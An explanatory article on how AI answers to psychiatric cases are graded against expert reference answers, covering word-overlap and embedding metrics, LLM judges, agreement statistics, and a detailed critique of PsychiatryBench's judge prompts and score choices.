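# Grading AI answers to psychiatric cases against expert reference answers

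## What is being graded when a model answers a psychiatric case?

Researchers test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on psychiatry by giving them written cases. Each case describes a patient and ends with a question, such as how to manage the patient's care. The model replies in free text, and a grader compares this candidate answer with a reference answer that an expert wrote for the same case. *PsychiatryBench* (Fouda, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) draws such cases and answers from psychiatric textbooks and casebooks. The grade is often a similarity score, which measures how closely the candidate answer matches the reference.

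A clinician reading the same reply would want to know whether the assessment is right and whether following the plan would harm the patient. Similarity to a reference answer is a proxy for both, and how well it works depends partly on what a case and an answer contain.

### What the case contains

Most of a psychiatric case is the patient's history. *Diagnostic formulation* (Kuruvilla and Kuruvilla, 2010), a guide for trainees facing psychiatry exams, gives the example of Mrs. R., a 30-year-old schoolteacher who lives with her husband and four-year-old son. Over two months she has become increasingly depressed, with little energy and much self-reproach, and she has stopped going to work. Her depression began after a termination of pregnancy that she had mixed feelings about. She had a similar episode after her son's birth and recovered in about two months on antidepressants.

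Nearly everything in the answer depends on details like these, which real notes often lack. *Audit of Psychiatric History Taking and Mental State Examination Clerking* (Mustafa, Sambhi and colleagues, 2026) checked 35 inpatient records in North Wales against 60 criteria. Overall compliance was 50.6%, but it was only 22.9% for past psychiatric history and 10% for the core symptoms of anxiety. The writer of a textbook case has usually already picked out what matters, so the model starts with information that a ward doctor may have to go and find.

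The mental state examination is psychiatry's counterpart to the physical examination. *From observation to evidence* (Oyesanya and Correll, 2026) lists its usual headings: appearance, behaviour, affect (the emotion a patient shows), mood, speech, thought process, thought content, cognition and insight. The examination covers both signs, which the examiner observes, and symptoms, which the patient reports. An entry for Mrs. R might read "slow speech, little facial expression, believes she has failed her son, no hallucinations, accepts that she is ill".

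Physical findings make up the rest. A year ago, Mrs. R's doctors found an underactive thyroid, which can itself cause tiredness and low mood. She takes treatment for it. Psychiatrists can overlook such findings. *Head to Toe Psychiatry* describes a woman whose visible leg discomfort nobody explored until a new psychiatrist noticed how she walked.

### What a good answer contains

The differential diagnosis lists the conditions that could explain the patient's presentation, in order of likelihood, with the evidence for and against each. For Mrs. R, a recurrence of depression comes first because she has had a similar episode before, followed by poorly controlled thyroid disease. Kuruvilla and Kuruvilla advise candidates to think twice before naming more than three or four possibilities, so a longer list isn't necessarily better.

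A case formulation goes further and explains why this person fell ill now and what keeps the illness going. It assesses the facts instead of only repeating them, as a summary does. Clinicians often sort the causes by timing. Mrs. R's earlier episode suggests a predisposition, and the termination looks like the trigger. If her husband drank heavily, that could be keeping her from getting better. Fouda and colleagues do not systematically test this kind of narrative formulation.

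Risk assessment covers danger to the patient or to others, above all suicide. *Trends in suicidal behavior at a general hospital emergency department*, a study from southern Brazil, lists the questions that doctors there ask. They ask whether, in the past month, the patient has wished to be dead, meant to harm herself, thought of suicide, thought of a method, or made an attempt, and whether she has ever attempted suicide. Each yes adds points, and the total puts the risk at none, low (1 to 5), moderate (6 to 9) or high (10 or more). Mrs. R's history above does not mention suicide. A model can't interview her, but a good answer would point out that somebody has to ask her about it.

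The management plan sets out the care that follows from all this. Kuruvilla and Kuruvilla divide it into further investigations, immediate steps and long-term treatment. They want a reason for each test. They also want the dose, route and expected response for each drug, and what to do about side effects. A plan for Mrs. R might start with repeating her thyroid test and talking to her husband, then deciding whether to treat her in hospital or at home, and then prescribing the antidepressant that worked last time.

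Follow-up is what somebody checks or changes after that first treatment decision. Here it could mean seeing her within two weeks, repeating the suicide questions, checking for side effects and setting a date to reconsider the drug if she has not improved. *A Clinical Perspective on Multidimensional Assessment of Clinical High-Risk States for Psychosis* recommends writing down the reasons for follow-up and any remaining uncertainty, and puts urgent safety needs first at every stage.

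Experts do not fully agree on this list of parts. In a 1983 survey of British psychiatric examiners that Kuruvilla and Kuruvilla cite, 82% counted management as part of a formulation, 60% included causes and 7% included the physical examination. One expert's reference answer may therefore omit a part that another expert would require.

### Why so much rests on judgement

Laboratory tests are used in psychiatry mostly to find or rule out physical causes. A blood test can show whether Mrs. R's thyroid treatment is working, but none can show that she has a depressive disorder.

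The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) and the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD) define the diagnoses. *Is justice served by reliance on ICD and DSM classifications*, a paper about psychiatric evidence in court, says that both manuals rest on consensus about clusters of symptoms, with no objective laboratory measure behind them. Researchers have looked hard for such measures. According to the review *From case-control averages to validated subgroups*, candidate markers in blood and spinal fluid often show small to moderate differences between groups, and patients overlap substantially with controls. Such a marker may be useful in research but of little help to a doctor assessing an individual patient.

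This may change. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) presented five papers on where the manual should go next. *APA explores biomarkers’ potential to reshape mental health diagnosis* (Becker's Behavioral Health) reports that the association is considering including biological markers in future editions, though the markers still lack validation for routine use.

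In the meantime clinicians have to interpret. Oyesanya and Correll give the example of poor hygiene. In a patient with schizophrenia it may reflect avolition, a loss of goal-directed behaviour. In someone with no diagnosis and no other signs of mental illness it is much weaker evidence of anything. The notes use the same words in both cases, so the right reading depends on the context. Because of this, someone testing a model on Mrs. R has to compare its answer with what another clinician wrote, whereas someone testing a model that reads scans for tumours can often check it against a biopsy.

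### Why multiple choice gave way to open answers

Multiple-choice questions avoid the grading problem because a program can check the chosen letter against an answer key. Models now do very well on them. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested fourteen models on 3,076 medical questions, and the best scored 94.7% on a set from the US licensing exam, against 87% for human experts. They then hid the answer options from twelve of the models and had another model judge the free-text replies. On the questions that could be asked without options, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model dropped by roughly 24 to 40 percentage points.

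Some of that drop may come from the wording of the questions, because one that asks "which of the following" can have several defensible answers once the options are removed. But the drop was large for every model, so wording probably doesn't explain all of it. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) offers the more obvious explanation that multiple-choice questions test whether a model can recognise the right answer, while much clinical work requires producing one.

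*EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about hospital discharge summaries, however, tested 23 models on the same questions in both formats and found that the formats ranked the models similarly. The rank correlations were 0.88 and 0.89 for the two types of question, where 1 would mean an identical order. Multiple choice is a poor way to measure how much a model can do without help, but if this result holds more widely, it is a reasonable way to find out which model is better.

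The case for open answers is even stronger for management plans, because a list of options removes the hard part of the task. If "ask about suicidal thoughts" is one of four choices, the model no longer has to think of it. But a sound plan can take many forms, so a person or an automated grader has to decide whether a particular one is acceptable.

### Four ways to grade an open answer

A text metric is a formula that compares the candidate answer with the reference answer. Some metrics count the short word sequences the two answers share. Others convert each answer into a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning, then measure how close the two lists are.

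An LLM judge is a second language model. Its prompt contains the question, the candidate answer and the reference answer, along with instructions for scoring how well the two answers match.

A rubric breaks the task into criteria, such as "asks about suicidal thoughts" or "checks thyroid function", and the grader marks each as met or not met, often for points. The grader can be a person or a model.

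In expert review, qualified clinicians read the case and judge the answer themselves, with or without a scoring form. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, call human review within a clinical workflow the gold standard, but note that it is hard to scale and that reviewers may not reach consensus.

Text metrics and LLM judges given a reference answer score a model's answer by its similarity to that reference. A rubric can also reward steps that the reference lacks, if the rubric lists them. A clinician can object to something that nobody anticipated.

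### Reliability and validity

A grading method is reliable if different graders, or the same grader on another day, give an answer the same mark. It is valid if the mark measures what matters, which here means a correct assessment and safe care. A method can be reliable without being valid. For example, two graders who award marks by word count will always agree, but their marks won't measure whether the assessment is correct or the care is safe.

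British psychiatry has had a similar argument about how to examine trainees. They used to sit a "long case", in which they assessed a real patient and discussed the findings with examiners. Patients varied in difficulty and examiners varied in style, and Kuruvilla and Kuruvilla report that some studies found the marks' reproducibility to be as low as 0.24. In 2008 the Royal College of Psychiatrists replaced the long case with a structured examination to make the marks more reliable. Critics questioned the new examination's validity because the College had dropped its test of whether a candidate can combine a whole interview into one account.

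Similar doubts apply to tests of models. A test has construct validity, a term from psychological testing, if it measures the underlying ability it is supposed to measure. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025), experiments with real clinical data exposed significant gaps in popular medical benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks from many fields, reports that such gaps are common. In mental health, Lokadjaja, Kho and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health*, reviewed 41 studies and found only 13 that checked models against clinicians' assessments using real patient data. Most relied on substitutes such as written vignettes, exam questions or social media posts.

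### Measuring agreement

Reliability is the easier of the two to put a number on. The simplest number is the share of answers on which two graders agree, but it can flatter them. Suppose they each mark 100 answers as safe or unsafe. Both say "safe" for 84 and "unsafe" for 4, and they split over the other 12, six each way. That is 88% agreement. But each grader calls 90% of the answers safe, and two people doing that at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce:

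κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is 0.06 / 0.18, or 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The low value reflects real disagreement, because the graders agreed on only four of the 16 answers that at least one of them called unsafe. Li, Gao and Yu (2023) warn in *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters* that kappa can mislead when one category dominates, so the raw counts are useful too.

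Agreement between human experts is rarely close to 1, which would be perfect agreement. When Philipp and colleagues asked ten physicians to mark short answers for correctness, agreement between pairs of physicians averaged 0.612. Oyesanya and Correll put agreement on DSM-5 diagnoses at 0.4 to 0.6.

Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, so on a scale from 1 to 5, a 4 against a 5 counts as badly as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when the two marks are close. The quadratic version sets the credit at 1 − (d / (k − 1))², where d is the number of steps between the two marks and k is the number of points on the scale. On a five-point scale, marks one step apart get a credit of about 0.94, two steps 0.75, three steps 0.44 and four steps 0.

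The choice of kappa version can change how strong the agreement appears. *Rating scales to inform balance exercise difficulty during rehabilitation* (Klatt, Bao and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,658 pairs of five-point ratings by patients and a physical therapist. The two matched exactly 59% of the time. Plain kappa was 0.42 and quadratic kappa was 0.74, which the researchers class as moderate and substantial agreement, respectively. Both values come from the same ratings, but quadratic kappa penalizes near misses less. That leniency seems fair for balance exercises, but in psychiatry one step on the scale might separate an acceptable plan from a harmful one, and quadratic weighting would still give 94% of the credit.

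Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, measures how similarly two graders order the answers, regardless of the size of the marks. It runs from 1 (identical order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reversed). McKinney and colleagues caution that correlation is not agreement. If an LLM judge gives three answers 90, 80 and 70, and clinicians give them 60, 50 and 40, the rank correlation is 1. But with a pass mark of 65, the judge passes all three answers and the clinicians fail them all.

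## How do text metrics measure closeness to a reference answer?

Text metrics are reliable because a formula always gives the same two texts the same score. They also cost almost nothing to run, so researchers can use them to score thousands of answers. Their validity depends on what the formula counts.

### Counting shared words

The older metrics count words. BLEU comes from machine translation and dates from 2002. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a similar family of measures for judging a computer's summary against ideal summaries written by people. The simplest of them, ROUGE-1, looks at single words:

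precision = shared words / words in the candidate answer

recall = shared words / words in the reference answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision drops when the candidate answer contains words that the reference lacks, and recall drops when it omits words from the reference. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low.

Suppose the reference answer for a patient with bipolar disorder is "Start lithium and review the patient within one week", and two models reply as follows.

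| Candidate answer | Shared words | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-1 (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop lithium and review the patient within one week" | 8 | 8/9 | 8/9 | 0.89 |
| "Begin lithium, with an appointment in seven days" | 1 | 1/8 | 1/9 | 0.12 |

The first answer scores more than seven times as high as the second, even though its advice about the drug is the opposite of the expert's and the second answer's advice matches the expert's.

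Metrics that compare sequences of words still score the first answer much higher. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. "Stop lithium" is the only pair in the first answer that the reference lacks, so that answer scores 7/8, or 0.88, while the second scores 0. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps, and again gives the two answers 0.89 and 0.12.

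BLEU usually combines the precisions for sequences of one, two, three and four words. For the first answer, these are 8/9, 7/8, 6/7 and 5/6. Multiplying them and taking the fourth root gives 0.86. BLEU also penalizes very short candidates, which could otherwise reach high precision with only a few safe words. The second answer shares no word pair with the reference, so it scores 0 when graded on its own, unless the researchers use a smoothed version of the formula.

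### Comparing meanings

Embedding metrics try to solve the problem of synonyms. An embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, that stands for a text, and texts that people use in similar ways tend to get similar vectors. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors, a and b, point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), that is 12 + 12 = 24. Each vector has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The maximum is 1, vectors at right angles get 0, and vectors pointing in opposite directions get −1. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but the calculation is the same.

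The simplest method makes one vector for each whole answer and compares the two. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, compare the texts piece by piece instead. A language model such as BERT splits both texts into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a vector that also reflects the rest of the sentence. The program then finds the most similar candidate token for every reference token and averages those similarities to get recall. Precision is the same calculation in the other direction. If the reference tokens are x₁, x₂ and so on, up to m of them, and the candidate tokens are y₁, y₂ and so on, up to n, the formulas are:

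recall R = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

precision P = (1/n) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

BERTScore F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

This helps the second lithium answer, since "begin" can match "start" and "days" can partly match "week". Zhang and colleagues give a similar example, in which the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although the second is the correct paraphrase. They tested BERTScore on the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, and its scores matched human judgements more closely than those of existing metrics.

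BERTScore helps much less with the first lithium answer. Even if "start" had no match and the other eight words matched perfectly, recall would still be 8/9, or 0.89. In practice "start" and "stop" probably have fairly similar vectors, because people use them in the same kinds of sentence, so the score would be even higher. Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weighting that makes rare words count for more, but "start" is common in treatment plans, so the weighting might make the error count for even less.

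Comparing whole texts has the same weakness. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compared "No evidence of tumour" with "Evidence of tumour" using three embedding models and found cosine similarities of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96. For "History of diabetes" and "No history of diabetes", the similarities ranged from 0.56 to 0.97, so the score can depend heavily on the embedding model. McKinney and colleagues warn that embedding metrics can miss negations and numbers, which are common in psychiatric notes ("no suicidal thoughts", "400 mg"). They add that researchers designed both kinds of metric for shorter texts than language models typically write.

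### Scores for answers that are wrong

*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tested BERTScore on answers that should have been badly wrong. The researchers took 81 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, and gave seven models the abstracts of those studies. Each model wrote an overall conclusion, which the researchers compared with the published one. They then repeated the test after reversing the factual claims in every abstract, and the models wrote false conclusions from the false evidence.

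Mean BERTScores were nearly the same with the true abstracts and the negated ones. Gemini Flash 2.5's mean fell from 0.855 to 0.845 with the negated abstracts, while the mean rose slightly for five of the other six models and stayed the same for the sixth. A panel of LLM judges also graded the conclusions, and Gemini's average fell from 3.16 to 1.01 out of 5.

A drop of 0.01 may matter more than it seems to, because BERTScore values cluster near the top of the scale. In *WILSON* (2026), a study of computer-written pathology descriptions, they ranged from about 0.83 to 0.89, and the researchers argue that differences of 0.01 to 0.02 are not negligible in that range. Zhang and colleagues suggest spreading the values out by scoring a million random pairs of sentences to find a baseline b, then converting each score s to (s − b) / (1 − b). With a baseline of 0.80, Gemini's two scores would become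 0.275 and 0.225. But the conversion increases the uncertainty by the same factor as the difference. The standard errors on Gemini's original scores were 0.011 and 0.012, about as large as the drop, and most of the other models' scores moved in the wrong direction.

*ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed test on chest X-ray reports. A language model rewrote real reports, changing one aspect at a time, and clinicians checked the results. Half of the 400 pairs contain an error that could affect the patient's care, such as a 3 cm mass becoming 8 cm, and half contain a harmless change, such as "lesion" for "mass". A good metric should score the harmless changes higher, but these three metrics scored the errors higher.

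| Metric (average score, 0 to 100) | Clinically significant errors | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 78.5 | 41.9 |
| ROUGE-L | 87.9 | 66.0 |
| BERTScore | 97.3 | 93.0 |

The design explains part of this. The researchers kept plenty of surrounding text in the pairs with significant errors and often cut it from the harmless pairs, so the dangerous reports had more identical text to match. I wouldn't read much into the exact gaps.

 

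But real answers also have correct text around their errors. One wrong number in a 300-word management plan lowers the ROUGE-1 score by about 1/300, however much harm it could do. BERTScore averaged 99.1 when the significant error was in a size or distance.

*MedMeta* uses research summaries and *ReEvalMed* uses X-ray reports, which are more uniform than psychiatric plans, so the size of the effect could differ for psychiatric cases. But averaging hides a single wrong word in the same way in any subject.

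### Matching diagnoses and drug names

*PsychBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a separate benchmark from *PsychiatryBench*, tested 16 models on 300 real inpatient cases from three Chinese hospitals. One task was to write a differential diagnosis. Adding a single worked example to the prompt noticeably raised BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, but accuracy on the main diagnosis hardly changed and accuracy on the alternative diagnoses fell slightly. The most likely explanation is that the example showed the models how such notes are usually worded, and matching that wording raised their scores.

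On the same task, BERTScore was significantly higher for correct answers than for answers in which the model had misunderstood the diagnostic criteria. Still, Wang and colleagues considered BERTScore and the other text scores too limited for medicine and added more metrics. One uses a separate program to extract the medical terms from both texts, then compares the two sets of terms using F1. That program has an F1 of only 0.66 at finding the terms, so it introduces errors. And if it extracts just "lithium" from both "start lithium" and "stop lithium", the metric will score them as a perfect match.

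For the principal diagnosis, the researchers compared ICD-10 codes rather than prose. Each model chose from a list of 77 diagnoses. An exact match with the reference code scored 1, a code with the same first three characters but a different ending scored 0.5, and anything else scored 0. The 16 models, all from 2024 or earlier, averaged 48.5%.

The half mark can be generous. Suppose the reference answer is F31.4, which means bipolar disorder with a current episode of severe depression, without psychotic symptoms. An answer of F31.1, bipolar disorder with a current manic episode, gets 0.5 for the right disorder, but a doctor would treat the two episodes very differently.

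Drug recommendations have three scores. Suppose the reference lists lithium and then quetiapine, and the model recommends lithium, olanzapine and valproate, in that order.

| Score | Definition | In this example | Average of the 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication Match Score | Matching drugs / drugs the model recommends | 1/3 | 33.3% |
| Recommendation Coverage Rate | Matching drugs / drugs in the reference | 1/2 | 36.3% |
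| Top Choice Alignment Score | 1 if both lists have the same first drug, otherwise 0 | 1 | 10.6% |

The first two metrics, match score and coverage, are precision and recall computed on drugs instead of words. They need to be read together because a model could get 100% coverage by recommending all 34 drugs on the prompt's list, which included every drug in the reference answers. If the reference answer contained two drugs, the model's match score would be about 6%.

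The reference is whatever drugs the patient was taking on leaving hospital. Wang and colleagues treat those drugs as having worked for the patient, but acknowledge that this is "not a unique answer". Any drug outside the reference therefore counts as a miss, whether it is a reasonable alternative or a dangerous choice. When the researchers examined the models' mistakes separately, the most common type, at 33%, was treatment that conflicted with the patient's current condition. This was often an antidepressant for someone with pronounced manic or psychotic symptoms, which the drug could worsen.

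Name matching can pick up real faults. When the researchers told the models to reason step by step, the average match score fell from 35.3% to 28.5%. They read the answers and found that the models tended to recommend drugs already in the patient's records, even ones that had worked poorly. The psychiatrists who wrote the prescriptions had more often switched to something else.

But a drug's name is only a small part of a prescription. The prompt asked the models to consider interactions and side effects and to explain their choices, and none of the three scores takes those explanations into account. For example, an effective dose of lithium is close to a toxic one, so the doctor has to set the dose carefully and order regular blood tests to check the lithium level, kidneys and thyroid. The doctor also has to ask about other medicines, because common painkillers such as ibuprofen can raise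 the lithium level. A model that covers all of this gets the same three scores as one that writes only "lithium" or one that recommends ten times the usual dose.

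## How does a language model grade an answer against a reference?

A text metric scores "start lithium" and "stop lithium" as nearly the same, but a language model can recognise that they are opposites. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes using one model to grade another as a cheaper alternative to human graders, and traces the practice to a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues.

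An LLM judge's scores depend on its instructions. Fouda and colleagues included their judge's instructions in PsychiatryBench, so the paper shows in unusual detail how a judge scores an answer against a reference.

### What PsychiatryBench contains

The benchmark has 5,188 items from thirteen textbooks, casebooks and revision guides. Most cases involve adult outpatients, and few are emergencies. About 70% of items have an answer key. These include multiple-choice questions, mock exams, a task in which the model picks disorders from a DSM list, and extended matching questions, where several short cases share one list of options. The extended matching questions appear twice in the total, as 277 sets and as 1,037 single questions. Counting only the sets leaves 4,151 items.

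The LLM judge scores the other 1,503 items, which are open-ended.

| Task | Items | What the model has to write |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 467 | A likely diagnosis or a differential diagnosis |
| Management Plan | 337 | A full plan of care |
| Mental QA | 326 | A definition or explanation of a psychiatric term |
| Treatment | 258 | A choice of treatment, with reasons |
| Clinical Approach | 56 | How to investigate the case and what to rule out |
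| Sequential QA | 32 | Answers to six linked questions about one patient |
| Treatment Follow-Up | 27 | What to do after treatment has begun |

The items aren't all independent. For example, the 467 diagnosis items use only 295 patient histories. The books had no ready-made questions for Clinical Approach, so Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them and people checked them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the models tested, though it ranked only in the middle on that task.

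### From a case to a score

One Management Plan item comes from the casebook *100 Cases in Psychiatry*. A 34-year-old woman has a dental abscess but is too frightened of dentists to have it treated. The item contains her history, her mental state examination and the question "What can you do to help?"

Fouda and colleagues send all of this to the model under test and ask it to answer as a psychiatrist would, in full sentences, and to explain its reasoning. They had tried several wordings for such requests and kept the ones that produced the best performance, so the scores probably overstate the models' ability a little. In this example the model is Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its "thinking" mode, which works through the problem before answering. It writes a plan several paragraphs long.

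A program then puts the plan and the textbook's answer into a second prompt and sends it to the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The judge must identify the key parts of the textbook's answer, such as risk and treatment, and check whether the plan covers them correctly and for similar reasons. Style and repetition don't count. The judge returns a score of 90.

The judge's prompt does not include the case. If Mrs. R's notes recorded a bad reaction to a drug and a model prescribed that drug again, the judge could not detect the mistake unless one of the two answers mentioned the reaction. Under the Mental QA instructions, the judge should consider the patient's history, but the prompt has no slot for it.

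The last step is an average. If a model's scores on N items are S₁, S₂ and so on, its score for the task is:

task score = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N

Sonnet's mean score over the 337 management plans is 88.6. The mean could be 88.6 because nearly every plan scored about 89, or because 331 plans scored 90 and six scored 10, and a clinician would care a great deal about those six.

In sequential QA, the judge receives all six answers at once and has to score each one, average the scores and return only the average. In the published example, five answers score 90 and one scores 100, so the average is 91.7, but the overall score is listed as 90. The error is small, and a program could calculate the average instead.

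### What the numbers mean

The instructions define five points on the scale, known as anchors. The wording varies by task, and for management plans the anchors amount to this:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No meaningful overlap with the reference answer |
| 50 | Some relevant elements, but with major steps missing, serious inaccuracies or a significantly wrong approach |
| 75 | Most of the key steps and reasoning, with minor omissions or inaccuracies |
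| 90 | Very close, with slight gaps or differences in emphasis |
| 100 | The same steps, reasoning and actions, in any wording |

Three of the five anchors are in the top quarter of the scale, and none are between 0 and 50, so the judge has little guidance on how to separate a weak plan from a useless one. The description of 50 also covers very different faults, so a plan that leaves out a major step and a plan that recommends the wrong treatment can both get 50.

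The judge's scores seem to cluster at the anchor values. On Clinical Approach, seven of the fifteen models have mean scores between 90.0 and 90.2. Those seven range from 75.1 to 84.5 on the benchmark overall, so they are unlikely to be equally good at this task. More likely, the judge gives 90 to almost any competent answer, in which case the task can't rank the better models.

The judge must also reply with only the number. These replies are easy for a program to read and take little compute to generate. But someone who sees a 75 can't tell whether the answer left out a suicide assessment or an unlikely alternative diagnosis. The rule also stops the judge from writing out a comparison before choosing a score.

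### The 2025 results

Fouda and colleagues tested fifteen models released between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. GPT-5, on its medium thinking setting, had the highest overall average at 84.5, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking at 83.7. GPT-oss, an open model from OpenAI, came last with 72.3. The journal version, published in April 2026, has the same scores. Newer models have since replaced the leaders, so the ranking reflects only the models available in 2025.

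The overall average combines seven similarity scores, three scores for answers marked against a key, and two F1 scores from the classification task. All twelve count equally, however many items a task has, so one of the 27 follow-up items has about 50 times the weight of one of the 1,353 multiple-choice questions.

A similarity score is also not the percentage of answers that were correct, so GPT-5's score of 88.2 on Diagnosis doesn't mean that 88% of its diagnoses were right. In the classification task, where it had to name the specific disorders in each case, it got the full set exactly right only 45% of the time. That task is stricter, since a model that finds one of two disorders gets no credit for an exact match.

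### Choosing the judge's prompt

The researchers compared three prompts for the judge model. The first was basic. Gemini 2.0 Pro wrote the second, which includes two scored examples. GPT-4.5 wrote the third, which awards up to 40 points for the main diagnosis, 30 for the alternative diagnoses and 30 for the reasoning.

They ran each prompt on four models and counted how many of 66 samples got the same output from two models. They assumed that a neutral prompt would lead different models to interpret the task the same way.

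| Pair of models | Basic prompt | Prompt with examples | Prompt with points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 and LearnLM | 56 | 62 | 41 |
| Llama and LearnLM | 56 | 59 | 12 |
| Llama and DeepSeek-R1 | 50 | 57 | 13 |
| GPT and Llama | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT and DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT and LearnLM | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Fouda and colleagues chose the prompt with examples because it produced the most agreement. But with that prompt, the GPT model did not match any of the other three models on any sample. Differences of clinical opinion are unlikely to explain this, so GPT may have formatted its replies differently or used different numbers.

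Counting exact matches also favors coarse scoring. Two judges that mostly give either 75 or 90 will often match, while two that add up points can give the same answer 78 and 81 and be counted as disagreeing. Agreement between models is evidence that the scores are reliable, but not that they are valid.

One example in the chosen prompt has a plainly wrong score. Its reference answer lists delirium, substance intoxication, delirium from substance withdrawal, and "mental retardation", an outdated term for intellectual disability. The candidate answer gives Alzheimer's disease as the main diagnosis and three other dementias as alternatives. The two lists share no diagnosis, so the score should be at or near 0. The example gives it 75, the anchor for an answer that gets the main diagnosis and most of the important alternatives right.

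Confusing delirium with Alzheimer's disease would matter in a hospital. Delirium usually develops over hours or days and often has an urgent, potentially fatal cause, such as an infection or alcohol withdrawal, while Alzheimer's develops over years. A doctor who mistakes delirium for dementia may not look for the cause in time.

In the prompt's other example, the reference answer is severe alcohol use disorder, the candidate answer is mild alcohol use disorder, and the score is 50. A judge that learned from these two examples would give more credit for naming the wrong illnesses than for naming the right illness with the wrong severity.

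It isn't clear whether this error affected the published scores. Fouda and colleagues say they used the prompt with examples in the final evaluation, but their list of prompts for each task includes a diagnosis prompt with nearly identical instructions and no examples. If they gave the judge that prompt instead, the dementia example had no effect on the scores. Either way, nobody caught the error while choosing the prompt, and counting matching outputs could not have revealed it.

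### Choosing the judge

Fouda and colleagues also compared three possible judges by having each score five models on diagnosis cases. LearnLM is a Google model for education, and GPT-4o mini is a small OpenAI model.

| Model under test | LearnLM | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.0 | 74.0 | 52.8 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 70.7 | 77.4 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 2 Pro | 72.3 | 77.8 | 60.7 |
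| Gemini 2 Thinking | 72.0 | 77.2 | 58.7 |
| QwQ-32 | 72.7 | 76.3 | 56.4 |
| Highest minus lowest | 11.7 | 3.8 | 8.6 |

All three judges rank DeepSeek-R1 last, but each ranks a different model first. The rank correlation between Llama and GPT-4o mini is 0.9, while LearnLM's correlations with them are 0.3 and 0.1. These correlations are rough because they are based on just five models.

Judges differ even more in the scores they give than in how they rank the models. DeepSeek-R1's score varies by up to 21 points depending on the judge, while only 12 points separate the best and worst of the fifteen models in the final ranking. So a score of 85 from one judge can't be meaningfully compared with a score from another.

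The researchers chose Llama because they thought it gave "higher and more discriminating scores". Its scores were the highest of the three models', but they also had the narrowest spread. The researchers cite the gap between DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2 Pro as evidence of Llama's sensitivity, but that gap is 3.8 points with Llama, smaller than the 7.9 with GPT-4o mini and the 11.4 with LearnLM.

LearnLM's wider spread of scores could be noise, so Llama's narrow spread doesn't make it the worst judge. Finding out which judge best tells good answers from bad would require comparing the judges' scores with clinicians' opinions of the same answers. Fouda and colleagues say that Llama's scores matched expert review, but they report no data from such a review. They write in their limitations section that full validation by a panel of psychiatrists was beyond the scope of the work.

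The lack of a panel also makes the judge's errors impossible to correct. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes how most evaluations treat a judge's output as the truth or apply rough fixes, and proposes building the judge's error rates into the estimate instead. The simplest version of the idea uses pass and fail marks. Psychiatrists grade a sample of answers, which reveals how often the judge passes sound answers (t) and how often it passes unsound ones (f). If the judge passes a share q of all the answers, the share that is really sound is:

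p = (q − f) / (t − f)

Suppose the judge passes 95% of sound answers, 50% of unsound ones, and 86% of all answers. Then the share of answers that are sound is (0.86 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50), or 80%. Without the psychiatrists' sample, we wouldn't know the first two rates and couldn't correct the 86%.

### Is comparing easier than judging?

Llama 3.3 70B was both the judge and one of the fifteen models being graded. Fouda and colleagues acknowledge this circularity, but argue that the judge only had to compare each answer with an expert's, not make clinical judgements of its own.

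Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this defence on the same judge model in *Judging Against the Reference*. They took short factual questions from four collections and wrote two candidate answers to each, one that matched the original reference answer and one that matched a false replacement. The judge was given one of these references and had to mark a candidate as correct if it agreed with that reference. If the original reference was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, a plausible replacement might be Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, and a random one might be someone who never played football.

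With the original references, Llama 3.3 70B marked between 92% and 99% of the answers correctly. With the replacements, its accuracy fell.

| Question collection | Accuracy with random replacements | Accuracy with plausible replacements |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 85.7% | 96.9% |
| FreshQA | 70.3% | 97.4% |
| NQ-Open | 64.2% | 92.8% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 36.2% | 78.8% |

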